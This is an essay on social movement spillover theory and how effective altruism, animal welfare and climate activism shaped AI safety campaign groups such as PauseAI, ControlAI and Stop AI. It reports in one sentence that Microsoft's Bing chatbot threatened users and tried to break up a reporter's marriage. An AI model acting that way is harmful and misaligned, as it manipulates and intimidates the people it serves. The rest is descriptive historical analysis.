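# Social movement spillover and the origins of AI safety advocacy

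## What social movement spillover means

Social movement spillover is the influence of one social movement on another movement's ideas, tactics, leadership or organisation. The sociologists David Meyer and Nancy Whittier developed the concept in *Social Movement Spillover* (1994), using a case study of how the American women's movement changed the peace movement of the 1980s. One of their examples is the nuclear freeze campaign, which asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Two of its most prominent figures were women, the physician Helen Caldicott and the defence researcher Randall Forsberg, who drafted the campaign's founding appeal. Meyer and Whittier credit activists' acceptance of both women as leaders to the feminism of the preceding years.

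The same kind of question arises about AI safety advocacy, meaning public campaigning and lobbying to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, not technical research on those risks. Its possible sources include animal welfare, climate campaigning and effective altruism. Effective altruism is a network of people and funders who try to find and act on the most effective ways of doing good. Describing how much each source contributed requires careful wording.

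A social movement consists of organisations, informal networks and unaffiliated individuals engaged in a more or less coherent struggle for change. A frame is an account of what is wrong, who is responsible and what should be done. A tactic is a form of action, such as a march, a blockade, a hunger strike or lobbying. A movement community consists of the social circles, events, media and shared culture that surround the formal organisations and keep people attached to a cause. In a study of the women's movement in Bloomington, Indiana, *Social movement communities and cycles of protest*, Staggenborg (1998) includes feminist health clinics and women's music festivals in such a community, along with individuals who back the cause but belong to no group. Members are connected by culture, friendship and shared activities, and need not live near one another.

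### The 1994 study

To study one movement's influence on another, Meyer and Whittier examined how the women's movement affected the peace movement, using local and national evidence about both. They reported four effects. The peace movement adopted feminist frames, tactics that the women's movement had developed, and forms of organisation that built on feminist ways of avoiding hierarchy. More women also led it, both in the wing that worked through institutions and in the wing that took direct action.

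The Women's Pentagon Action shows most of this. On 16 November 1980 peace activists, feminists, environmentalists and lesbians protested together outside the Pentagon, and one participant published an account in Southern Exposure (1982). The protesters used a feminist frame, in which sexism, racism and militarism were parts of one problem. The writer, who had grown up in a Southern military town, connected the violence of armies with the rapes and beatings that were common knowledge there. The tactics were theatrical. Demonstrators moved through mourning, rage, empowerment and defiance, starting with a silent walk past the graves at Arlington Cemetery and ending by weaving ribbon and string across the Pentagon's entrances. Guards cut the web, and the women rewove it for hours. The women organised in affinity groups of perhaps a dozen people who trained together. Some members were ready to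 be arrested, and the others were there to support them through the courts.

It is hard to say how much of this came from feminism. The feminist newspaper *off our backs* called the action "an exciting cross-fertilization of ideas from different movements". It traced civil disobedience to the civil rights and anti-war movements, guerrilla theatre to 1960s feminists and the Yippies, a group of countercultural pranksters, collective decision-making to feminists and anarchists, and affinity groups to the campaign against nuclear power. The University of California Press's description of Barbara Epstein's history of nonviolent direct action also links affinity groups to that campaign. It says that affinity groups, consensus decisions and mass civil disobedience came together in two anti-nuclear groups, the Clamshell Alliance in New England and the Abalone Alliance in California, which then influenced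 both the peace movement and feminism. If that is right, some of what the peace movement seems to have taken from feminism came to both from the anti-nuclear movement.

These effects also need not happen at the same time. In most peace groups, according to the Southern Exposure article, women met and brought their demands to the full membership, which incorporated them, and then everyone carried on as before. Women had become more visible and perhaps more influential, but feminist analysis of war stayed at the margins. The War Resisters League, an American pacifist organisation, was one of the few exceptions. Its programme on feminism and nonviolence had run for more than five years and shaped the whole organisation's philosophy. This is the judgement of one activist, who worked for the League, but it is a useful check on the 1994 findings because it suggests that a movement's leadership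 can change well before its ideas do.

Meyer and Whittier also proposed four ways one movement can influence another: coalitions between organisations, overlapping movement communities, shared personnel, and changes in the external environment.

The women's peace camp at the Seneca Army Depot in New York State is a good example of a coalition. Activists suspected that the depot held missiles awaiting deployment. According to an account from Smith College, the organisers included the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, a long-established peace organisation, and small local groups such as Spinsters Opposed to Nuclear Genocide and the Upstate Feminist Peace Alliance. Planning the camp together gave the old league and the new feminist groups many chances to pick up each other's habits.

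Movements also influence each other, more loosely, through overlapping communities. The coverage in *off our backs* is a small example, since readers of a feminist newspaper learned about a peace protest from it. The Pentagon action was some women's first contact with organised lesbian feminism and other women's first demonstration of any kind. *Beyond Essentialism* (Brenner, 2016) describes a women's peace movement that drew in hundreds of thousands of women in the early 1980s, many of them new to politics, and built an international network of feminist peace activists. The newcomers had no earlier movement to carry anything over from, so whatever feminism they brought or found there must have reached them through friends, media and the general culture.

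Shared personnel is the easiest route to document because people's biographies show which movements they worked in. The writer in Southern Exposure began in the movement against the Vietnam War, left for anti-rape work once the troops were home, and then returned to peace organising at the War Resisters League, where she coordinated the programme on feminism and nonviolence. A record of her work in 1980 alone would show a feminist in the peace movement, but not her earlier move from peace activism to anti-rape work.

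The external environment is the least tangible of the four. A movement can change laws, institutions or public expectations, and a later movement then works under the new conditions even if the two have had no contact. This probably partly explains the acceptance of Caldicott and Forsberg, since a public used to women in authority was easier to lead. *Signals and Spillover* (Meyer and Boutcher, 2004) gives a clearer case from an earlier peace movement. The Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* showed that federal judges might side with a weak minority against elected officials. The movement against the Vietnam War later included many young lawyers who saw the federal courts as a possible ally.

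### What does not count as spillover

Spillover is a change in one organisation or movement that results from its contact with another. A coalition can lead to spillover, but two organisations can also share a platform without either changing. Not all researchers use the term this way. Wang's *Tactical Innovation in Protest* uses data on more than 23,000 American protest events between 1960 and 1995 and counts an event that spans dissimilar movements as spillover. Such events did tend to combine tactics in new ways, which makes them worth studying, but the measure shows only that causes appeared together, not that either movement changed. Ring-Ramirez and Earl's *Spillover Through Shared Agendas* (2021) distinguishes "issue bricolage", the sociological term for goals that overlap at a single protest, from "agenda spillover", which it reserves for one movement's serious or lasting adoption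 of another's goals.

Spin-off movements are harder to separate from spillover. A spin-off is a new movement that grows out of an earlier one, as part of the women's liberation movement grew out of women's frustration with their treatment in the civil rights and student movements. Whittier, in a 2013 review that Ring-Ramirez and Earl quote, counts spin-offs as spillover, but distinguishes movements that give rise to new challenges from movements that alter the form of other protests. The 1994 study is about the second kind, since the peace movement already existed and feminism changed it. Limiting spillover to changes in existing movements has a practical advantage, because one can compare a movement before and after the change. A spin-off has no such baseline, and it resembles its parent partly because it grew out of it.

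Activists can also read about a tactic and use it without knowing anyone who has tried it. Meyer and Boutcher call this emulation, and argue that it requires activists to believe that their situation is similar enough to the original and that the tactic has a reasonable chance of working without undue danger. The groups they list as taking up litigation after *Brown* include disability and animal rights organisations and the Pacific Legal Foundation, a conservative group that represents property owners against environmental regulation. Such a group could see that lawsuits might work without having civil rights veterans on its staff. Meyer and Boutcher count emulation as a mechanism of spillover, and it is hard to separate from other kinds of influence, because a famous victory both publicises a tactic and changes how courts respond to it. When a tactic is widely known, a group's use of it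 is weak evidence of which movement the group learned it from. Looking for exact copies does not settle the question either. *Diffusion Processes Within and Across Movements*, a chapter in a handbook of social movement research, points out that adopters translate and adapt what others invented.

Finally, two movements may be reacting to the same event rather than to each other. The Gulf War of 1990–91 brought out feminists, gay and lesbian groups, ethnic organisations, veterans of the Vietnam protests and younger peace activists. A count of marches that winter would show several movements rising together, mainly because of the war. Both explanations can be true, since Staggenborg expects such moments to renew old relationships and form new networks, through which movements can influence each other later. Meyer and Boutcher regard the general problem of identifying a movement's influence as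 extremely difficult, because the conditions that produce a movement often produce, at the same time, the changes later credited to it.

### A statistical test

One way to deal with shared causes is to measure them. Minkoff (1997), in *The Sequencing of Social Movements*, did this for the most famous pair in the field, the American civil rights movement and the women's movement that followed it. Sociologists already agreed that the first had helped the second. Minkoff asked whether the help came from protest or from organisation. Sit-ins and marches that won concessions might have shown other groups that those in power would give way. The growing number of civil rights groups might also have created a supply of funds, experienced activists and public acceptance that others could draw on.

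Minkoff used 23 editions of the *Encyclopedia of Associations*, a directory of national groups, to build a yearly census of 342 African-American and 402 women's organisations from 1955 to 1985. The census covered only membership organisations, not nonprofits run entirely by staff. Minkoff took counts of protest events from the *New York Times* index. The analysis predicted the yearly number of feminist protest events and of new women's organisations. Both civil rights measures came from two years earlier, so that the supposed cause preceded the effect. Minkoff controlled for women's participation in the labour force, the public's willingness to vote for a woman as president, the Democratic margin in the House of Representatives, foundation funding, the passage of laws favourable to women, and the women's movement's own earlier protests and organisations.

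The method was Poisson regression, which suits yearly counts. It models the logarithm of the expected count as a weighted sum of the predictors. The coefficient for Black organisations was 0.030, so each additional organisation was associated with about 3 percent more feminist protest events (e^0.030 ≈ 1.03). Each was also associated with about 2 percent more new women's organisations. Civil rights protest had no discernible effect on the founding of women's organisations.

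More Black protest was associated with less feminist protest, but this association weakened as the Democrats' margin in the House grew. Minkoff concludes that protest spreads from one movement to the next when allies hold power. The printed coefficients support a weaker claim, that a larger Democratic margin reduced the negative effect of Black protest without making it positive. With the two parties level, each Black protest event lowered the expected number of feminist events by about 1.4 percent, and each seat of Democratic margin reduced that effect by roughly 0.006 of a percentage point. At that rate, the effect would not reach zero until the margin was about 230 seats, and the largest margin of the period, after the 1964 election, was 155. The finding about organisations does not depend on this result.

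Minkoff also tested whether feminist activity had crowded out Black protest. In simple correlations, Black protest fell as feminist activity rose, but this relationship disappeared with the controls in place. The better predictors of the decline were the civil rights movement's own electoral gains and, less certainly, competition among its groups.

The finding about organisations is good evidence that one movement's growth helped another to grow, but it rests on only 31 yearly observations, and many of the series rose together. Women's participation in the labour force, for example, was highly correlated with the number of Black organisations, and Minkoff acknowledges that this overlap may hide the effects of some variables. Minkoff suggests that activists crossed over with ready-made models of organising, that groups shared resources, and that established organisations made funders and officials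 more willing to deal with new ones. These explanations are plausible, but the regression does not test them. In the terms of Whittier's review, the study tests whether one movement sets off new challenges. It does not test whether a movement takes over another's frames or tactics, which researchers have mostly examined through case studies.

### Preselected cases and a working test

Ring-Ramirez and Earl object that virtually all research on spillover, whether qualitative or quantitative, starts from movements that the researcher already expects to have influenced each other, often because there is already solid evidence of a connection. Meyer and Whittier chose feminism and peace, Minkoff chose civil rights and feminism, and many others have studied the civil rights movement's effect on its successors. This is selecting on the dependent variable, or choosing cases by the outcome the study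 is supposed to explain. As a result, the research cannot show how often neighbouring movements fail to influence each other, and it misses influence between pairs that nobody thought to examine. The one earlier exception they found, a study of tactics by Susan Olzak and S. C. Noah Uhrig, counted mere co-occurrence as spillover. Ring-Ramirez and Earl instead compare every possible pair of movements in each year.

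That remedy needs decades of coded protest data, which a young movement cannot supply. Anyone who asks how effective altruism or climate activism affected AI safety advocacy has also preselected the pair of movements, which is the practice Ring-Ramirez and Earl criticise. The claim can still be made easier to refute, and the four conditions below are meant to do that. They are an inference from Ring-Ramirez and Earl's objection, and none of the sociologists discussed here propose them as a test.

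1. The trait was present in the source movement first.
2. The trait was absent from the recipient before the two came into contact.
3. Someone can trace a route between them: a named coalition, a shared community, particular people, or a specific change in the environment.
4. No common cause explains the trait better, whether that is a shared event, a third movement that supplied both, or a tactic so familiar that anyone might have used it.

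The second condition needs adjusting for spin-offs because they did not exist before the contact. The nearest substitute is to compare groups whose founders came from the source movement with groups in the same field whose founders did not.

The litigation fund of the National Organization for Women, the feminist group founded in 1966, does well on all four. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) had been running a legal defence fund for decades, while the women's organisation was new and had none. Meyer and Boutcher cite research reporting that board members pressed for a litigating subsidiary, and legal scholars who found that the organisation deliberately copied the "methods, structures, and funding techniques" of the NAACP's fund. The League of United Latin American Citizens was another possible source, since it had backed a successful suit against segregated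 schools in California in the 1940s, but the feminists named the NAACP as their model. After *Brown*, everyone could see that the courts were open to such claims, but the ruling was not an independent common cause because the NAACP's own lawyers had won it.

The claim that the peace movement got affinity groups from feminism fails the fourth condition, and perhaps the first. Peace activists were using affinity groups by 1980, and feminists favoured that style of organising, but the campaign against nuclear power is a documented source for both movements.

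Caldicott and Forsberg are an intermediate case. Women had led peace organisations since the First World War, when the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom began, so the claim has to be limited to women's acceptance as leaders of a large national campaign of both sexes. Even that has another possible explanation, because women were steadily entering paid work and the professions. This would have produced more female physicians and defence researchers even without a women's movement, though feminists contributed to it too. Meyer and Whittier's attribution is reasonable, but to establish it one would want to know how the freeze campaign chose its leaders and whether campaigns with fewer ties to feminism were slower to accept women at the top.

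## How effective altruism and animal welfare shaped AI safety advocacy

No published study appears to apply Meyer and Whittier's scheme to AI safety. The nearest scholarly work, *Whose Safety?* (2026), is a critique of how the field deals with anti-Black racism. It follows Ahmed and colleagues in treating AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning researchers who share methods, funders and a commitment to preventing catastrophe. That term fits people who study AI risk better than people who march about it. Claims about what the marchers took from effective altruism or animal welfare are therefore inferences from documented careers, funding and statements, and many of the statements are activists' accounts of themselves.

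### Is effective altruism a social movement?

Effective altruism easily meets most of the definition. It has organisations, informal networks and many supporters who belong to neither. Scholars who write about AI tend to call it a movement without arguing that it is one, as *Measuring the Machine* (2026) does. It also has opponents, including the Trump administration, which has attacked it for promoting AI "doom", according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026).

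On balance, effective altruism meets the loose definition of a social movement, although it is a doubtful fit for the "more or less coherent struggle for change" part. Its causes range from caged hens to rogue AI, and much of it consists of deciding where to give money and which career to take, neither of which requires an opponent. A large foundation could have the same aims. But effective altruists also funded long fights with food companies over caged hens, which were clearly a struggle. Effective altruism is still an unusual source movement, because it had grants, jobs and arguments to pass on but little experience of protest.

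The idea of spillover is also hard to apply here because there was no earlier AI safety protest movement for effective altruism to change. As late as June 2025, when PauseAI was two years old, a writer from Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, offered lessons in Waging Nonviolence (2025) for "a future AI safety movement". The campaign groups are closer to spin-offs, so the useful comparison is between founders who came out of effective altruism and founders who did not.

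### The founders

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, started PauseAI in 2023, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, had published an open letter asking for a six-month halt to training the largest models. Will Petillo, who led volunteer onboarding at PauseAI, told the podcaster Jacob Haimes in 2025 that Meindertsma saw nobody doing sustained work to bring about such a halt. Petillo joined some months later, so this account is second-hand. At that point PauseAI was a chat server where Meindertsma did the work and most other people offered moral support.

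A handful of people came to PauseAI's first protest in May 2023, and by mid-2026 the organization had more than fifteen national groups, according to da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Meindertsma now sits on the board. Maxime Fournes, the chief executive, worked in deep learning for about ten years, then volunteered for PauseAI for two years, mostly in France.

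PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist. In 2023 she was organising protests independently, according to jacobjacob's introduction to *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher working on a doctorate at Oxford, leads PauseAI UK. Transformer places both in the effective altruism and "traditional" AI safety communities, and says Elmore has become increasingly critical of those communities.

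ControlAI, also from 2023, is an offshoot of the AI company Conjecture. Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI and is its chief executive (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Conjecture's co-founders Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour met in EleutherAI, an online community that builds open-source AI. Alfour, who now advises ControlAI, had expected AI to speed up technological progress and became alarmed after using GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking.

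Two of these campaign group leaders have a documented background in effective altruism, and several others came from business or AI engineering. There are too few leaders to give a meaningful percentage, but their backgrounds rule out effective altruism as the sole source of the campaign groups.

### What effective altruism passed on

Effective altruism's most obvious contribution to AI safety advocacy is the argument that advanced AI could cause human extinction. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and says effective altruism heavily influenced the field's later development. Yudkowsky also created LessWrong, a community blog where people debated the danger long before most of the public had heard of it. Petillo read about it there 10 or 15 years before the interview with Haimes, but took it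 seriously only when ChatGPT appeared.

The argument existed before the campaign groups did, and there is a traceable route from one to the other. But Petillo's route ran through LessWrong and did not need effective altruism. The claim that effective altruism gave the groups their argument has the same weakness as the claim that feminists gave the peace movement affinity groups, because a third community may have supplied both sides. A more defensible claim is that effective altruists funded and staffed the field that kept the argument circulating until the public was ready to hear it.

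The campaigners kept the older field's account of the problem but proposed a different remedy. The older field had mostly offered technical research, while PauseAI wants an international treaty that binds the companies. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, replying to da Rui and Fournes, guessed that about half of those who join care much less about extinction, the field's original worry, than about other grievances.

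The movement of people is better documented. Elmore and Miller were in the source community first, and PauseAI's German branch still looks for local organisers partly among effective altruists. It is harder to name a trait these people brought with them, because the groups Elmore and Miller lead ask for a pause and hold protests, and so does the organisation Meindertsma founded.

Effective altruism supplies much of AI safety's money. The main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, according to Transformer, whose main funder is also Coefficient Giving. Effective altruists' money built the field around the protest groups, but very little seems to have reached the groups themselves, and there is no good evidence that it built them. Wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the wider cause over a decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, while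 PauseAI has run on less than $600,000 in total since 2023. In late 2026 grassroots groups were still very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety, according to Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*. PauseAI and Gates were both appealing for donations, so they had reason to stress the shortage, but the gap is too large for that to explain it.

AI safety advocates also preferred inside strategy, which means seeking change by working with or within companies and governments instead of mobilising the public. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how people worried about AI took jobs in frontier labs, government and think tanks. It quotes Social Change Lab as saying that most advocacy had been "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy".

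Elmore argues that circumstances partly explain why AI safety advocacy consisted of experts talking to other experts. Before 2023 few politicians or voters took AI risk seriously, so no other approach was likely to get anywhere, and the technical people drawn to the subject liked working this way. If that is right, any group with such an obscure cause might have done the same, whatever its philosophy.

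Comparing the founders also counts against a transfer of tactics from effective altruism. Elmore and Miller came from effective altruism and lead groups that protest. ControlAI came out of an AI start-up and lobbies legislators without holding demonstrations, though its lobbyists talk openly about extinction, which many established policy groups avoided. Effective altruism's preference for working within institutions may well have shaped research institutes and think tanks, but Elmore took up protest because she thought that preference was a mistake.

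### Elmore's case for going public

Elmore set out her argument in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI risk a common topic of conversation. In a poll that August by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov, 82 percent of American adults wanted to go slowly and deliberately with AI. She thought the old reason for avoiding the public no longer applied, and that people in AI safety were still doing so out of habit.

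Elmore's main model was animal advocacy. The Humane League negotiates with food companies and also protests against them. Direct Action Everywhere is more radical; its activists might break into a factory farm at night, take animals out and film the conditions. A company facing that kind of attention is more willing to sign a voluntary welfare commitment with a more reasonable group. AI safety had reasonable people but almost nobody applying pressure. With enough pressure, Elmore argued, outside evaluators would no longer have to worry about losing access to a company's models, because the company would want the evaluation to calm its critics.

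She also objected that safety advocates who take jobs building AI make the danger look smaller, because most people do not expect someone who thinks a technology could kill everyone to help build it. She added that these jobs leave advocates dependent on the industry for their pay.

The main objection to a mass movement is that the public would take the issue in a direction its advocates did not intend. Petillo told Haimes that the established view in AI safety was that the subject was too complicated, and that people who wrongly thought they understood it would make things worse. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* opposes building a movement at all. Elmore herself considered politicisation the biggest risk. She imagined Donald Trump endorsing a pause and his opponents then starting to favour acceleration.

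She replied that AI would become political whatever the advocates did, and this has held up fairly well. When the Trump administration went after AI "doom", its target was effective altruism, the part of the field that had put most of its effort into inside work. Inside work did not keep AI safety out of partisan politics, although nobody can say whether the protests hastened the attack. The worry about drift has more support, given the Australian director's estimate of what new members care about. PauseAI responds to that worry by keeping its message to politicians and journalists on extinction.

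The idea of pairing negotiators with agitators does well on the working test for a transfer from animal welfare. Animal groups had the arrangement first, AI safety mostly lacked it, and Elmore had worked in animal welfare before AI safety and named the animal movement as her model. However, she also cited the suffragists and the temperance movement, and the idea is common to many causes. Protest itself is a weaker candidate, because Meindertsma's group was already protesting in May 2023 and nothing suggests that it got the idea from animal campaigners.

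### Corporate campaigns as a model

A more specific proposal was to copy the campaigns that persuaded food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Lewis Bollard, who worked on farm animal welfare at Open Philanthropy, counted about 3,000 corporate welfare policies that animal advocates had won in ten years. Of the companies whose cage-free deadlines had passed by the time of his count, 88 percent had kept their promise.

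The method needs paid staff who can focus on one company for as long as it takes. They start with a precise request, usually in a friendly meeting. If the company refuses, they turn to petitions, protests and bad publicity, while a gentler organisation offers to help it comply. Supporters of the idea saw policy institutes at one end of AI safety and PauseAI at the other, with nobody in between applying steady pressure to particular companies.

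Tyler Johnston set out to fill that gap. He had worked at The Humane League and the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, as he states in a funding application for The Midas Project, the watchdog group he founded. He had also raised the main objection to his own plan. In his experience a company's decision came down to a simple comparison:

*give in if the cost of withstanding the campaign ≥ the cost of meeting its demand*

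For a restaurant chain, the cost of giving in to a cage-free campaign is small and limited. Cage-free eggs cost perhaps 10 or 20 percent more, and eggs are only one ingredient. An AI company that slows down for safety might lose its place in the most valuable market in the world, so its cost of giving in may have no limit. Johnston pointed to Google's alarm when Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, even though Google had over 90 percent of the search market.

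Supporters replied that the race also increases the harm a campaign can threaten. If a few months' delay is ruinous, a campaign that threatens to cause one is a serious threat. Johnston accepted this and became much less sure of his objection. But the reply works only if campaigners can actually cause a delay, which campaigns that used bad publicity about eggs never had to do.

He also worried that a company could answer a campaign with something vague, because AI had no equivalent to the certified standard for "cage-free." His first campaign ran into a version of this problem. He had picked a fairly small target, the coding start-up Cognition, much as animal groups had begun with foie gras in local restaurants and worked up to McDonald's. He asked Cognition for a safety policy based on tests for dangerous capabilities, but it published an acceptable use policy, which sets rules for customers.

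Of the transfers considered here, corporate campaigning is the best supported, whether or not the tactic works. It was already established in animal welfare when Johnston brought it to AI safety, which had no group devoted to it, and he names animal welfare as his source. Other movements have run corporate campaigns too, for instance over Fair Trade coffee, but Johnston followed the animal groups' sequence by starting with a small target.

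Effective altruism also contributed. Its funders had paid for much of the animal campaigning, and the proposal to copy that campaigning circulated among effective altruists who already cared about both animal welfare and AI safety. In Meyer and Whittier's terms, effective altruism was the overlapping community through which the tactic spread from animal welfare.

AI campaigners learned other lessons through reading. *Go Mobilize* draws lessons for an AI pause campaign from the protests against genetically modified crops. Da Rui and Fournes's method, training organisers who then train others, comes from Ella Baker of the American civil rights movement. These are examples of the emulation that Meyer and Boutcher describe, and they show that animal welfare is one of several models for AI campaigners.

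### The breaks

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. PauseAI, quoted in Transformer, said they did so because its leaders "did not allow" them "to do illegal direct actions". This is one side's account of a quarrel, but it fits Stop AI's later reputation for blockades and hunger strikes. In November 2025 Stop AI announced that a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague. PauseAI US responded that it had not worked with Stop AI since the group's founding.

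PauseAI treats a protest as a way to show politicians how many voters care, and da Rui and Fournes think a rebellious image would spoil the effect. They grant that radicals can widen the range of acceptable opinion, which is close to what Elmore learned from animal advocacy. But they will not ally with anyone they expect to foster violence.

The refusal of illegal action is more simply explained by the need to attract middle-of-the-road voters than by the influence of effective altruism. Any organisation that wants those voters has reason to obey the law, and PauseAI's founder is not one of the leaders with a documented background in effective altruism. Elmore did report in 2023 that people in AI safety constantly feared that one group's behaviour would discredit the rest, a fear she had seldom met among animal advocates. The reluctance has also lasted. *From hunger strikes to human barricades*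 (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates and their openness to drastic measures.

Stop AI is also hostile to effective altruism. In February 2025, one of its protesters climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference to abuse a speaker who chaired a trust that oversees Anthropic. ControlAI is more polite but hardly less critical. Its explanation of its lobbying plan includes more than 500 words against Open Philanthropy.

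The plan's originator went further in February 2026, in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, accusing the community of spending a decade on respectable alternatives to telling people about extinction. The writer complains that potential funders kept asking why ControlAI did not choose something less awkward. The essay's evidence is that ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers and that 112 had backed its campaign. One critic counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the backers, looked up five, and found that just one had spoken about superintelligence. The signatures show that politicians will listen to talk of extinction, which some experts had apparently doubted, but they provide little evidence on whether talking about extinction works better than the research and policy work the essay attacks.

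Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, makes the related charge that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. Elmore gave the same warning in 2023 from inside effective altruism, and ControlAI, which came out of an AI start-up, reached a similar view. Because these critics have such different backgrounds, their criticism probably owes more to effective altruism's ties with the industry than to anything they brought from an earlier movement.

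## What AI protest took from the climate movement

Climate campaigning is another likely source for AI protest, and it also borrowed from an earlier movement. Hadden (2014), in *Explaining Variation in Transnational Climate Change Activism*, traced how ideas, activists and tactics from the global justice movement, best known for its protests against the World Trade Organization, spilled over into climate activism between 2007 and 2009. International climate protest grew and changed character, but the groups already working on climate change did not become more radical, which suggests that the newcomers formed a separate wing of the movement.

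An influx of climate activists into AI protest might leave groups like PauseAI largely unchanged. Three separate claims are easily confused: that climate activists founded AI safety groups, that AI groups copied climate methods, and that climate organisations later took up AI.

### Founders and organisers

PauseAI's founder was an entrepreneur, ControlAI grew out of an AI start-up, and Elmore's earlier activism was for animals. These backgrounds give little support to the idea that climate activists founded the AI safety groups.

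It is unclear whether Stop AI took its tactics from the climate movement. Its blockades look more like climate protest than anything PauseAI does, but the resemblance alone does not show that the tactics came from there. If Sam Kirchner or Guido Reichstadter had learned to block doors in a climate group, that would connect the two movements. Transformer traces Stop AI to an informal "No AGI" hashtag on social media and does not mention what either founder had campaigned for before.

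Some less prominent people did move from climate work to AI advocacy. Felix de Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US, began his career in environmental policy and told Transformer that climate campaigning had taught him not to trust industry or let it set the narrative. Minh Nguyen, a climate activist who switched to AI safety in 2021, works for a start-up. He opposes an alliance with broader anti-AI groups because he expects their members to misunderstand the problem. De Simone, by contrast, wants to work with anyone who accepts PauseAI US's proposals. These two careers are limited evidence of the climate movement's influence, particularly since the two men disagree about alliances.

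A climate activist helped to found one AI protest group, Britain's Pull The Plug, but not until the end of 2025. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* names the founders as Frieda Lurken and Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry. Lurken had also co-founded Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for mass civil disobedience. Pull The Plug's *About Us* page credits only "a small group of ordinary people". The group campaigns mainly on harms AI is already causing, so it is an awkward example of an AI safety group.

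### Advice to imitate climate activists

People were urging AI safety advocates to imitate the climate movement before PauseAI existed. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users and tried to break up a reporter's marriage in February 2023, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel said AI safety advocates should look to climate activists to see what works. His summary of what works, quoted in Transformer, was "panic, lobbying, and outrage".

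Hoel explained his reasoning more clearly in a follow-up essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, *How to navigate the AI apocalypse as a sane person*. He answered the objection that the incentives to build AI are too strong to resist by arguing that the incentives to use energy are stronger, yet societies still restrain energy use. He also saw AI as an easier target because only a handful of companies could afford to build the most advanced models. He compared technical research on controlling AI to carbon capture, which might help a great deal one day but is unwise to rely on. He wanted critics to seize on every misstep and lawmakers to make companies liable for what their models produce, and he rejected violence.

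Hoel cited a statement OpenAI released just after the Bing episode as proof that pressure works. This is weak evidence, because a company whose technology had just misbehaved in public had reason to make a statement even without pressure from activists. There is also no sign that Hoel's advice led to PauseAI, which took its central demand from the Future of Life Institute's open letter.

That spring a writer from the climate movement took a similar argument to effective altruists, in *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement*. The writer expected AI campaigners to go through the same stages as climate campaigners, from expert warnings to petitions to direct action. The essay credits Extinction Rebellion and similar groups with much of what governments had recently done about climate change. But it warns that copying methods from one movement to another fails, because movements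 differ in culture, organisation and history.

The research group Social Change Lab made the most systematic attempt to advise the field. In *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?*, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) found that civil society's response to AI was small, concentrated in the Global North, and split between people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction. They estimated funding for civic safety initiatives at less than 0.1 percent of global AI funding. They advised the field to coordinate more and to fund decentralised organising that mobilises the public.

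Cathy Rogers told Transformer that climate activists do very different things, from local protests to buying shares in energy companies, but agree on the goal of slowing and reversing global heating. She was not sure that AI's critics could ever agree on a single goal. She also described Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand home insulation. The public disliked the blockades, and the group said they had not achieved its goals. But Social Change Lab concluded from its research that the blockades made insulation a much more prominent issue, after which moderate groups won policy changes.

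Social Change Lab, which has studied both climate protests and AI campaigns, could be a route by which ideas passed from one movement to the other. Its director says in *How to mobilize people on AI risk* that its work has influenced decisions on hundreds of thousands of dollars of funding for movements. AI campaigners may not have taken its advice, however. In June 2025, the lab's writer in Waging Nonviolence still thought AI protests were scattered and local, whereas the climate movement had a global call for action. In 2026, a climate professional offered AI safety five more lessons in *Notes from the other existential risk*.

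### Blockades and hunger strikes

In February 2025 police arrested Reichstadter and two other Stop AI protesters after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. Later that year, according to Transformer, someone from San Francisco's public defender's office jumped on stage at an event to serve OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena to appear at the protesters' trial. Police made more arrests on 19 November 2026, when protesters gathered at Anthropic's headquarters on the day the company's shares began trading (Katsuyama, 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*).

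Reichstadter was also one of three people who went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices in September 2025. Another, Michael Trazzi, fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi had been to a PauseAI protest and found it too small and too short. He told Transformer that pressuring a company meant coming back every day and "actually being annoying".

On 23 November 2026 Elliot Callender, 22, started another hunger strike outside Anthropic. His main demand was that the company give up recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. He also wanted Anthropic to stop training AI and to put at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty (Davis, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, 2026). He listed eight conditions, any one of which would end the strike (TechSpot, *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day*,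 2026). He was prepared to go beyond 40 days and then move on to OpenAI (Ferreira, *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, 2026). On 2 December, when Pho wrote about him, he was on day ten.

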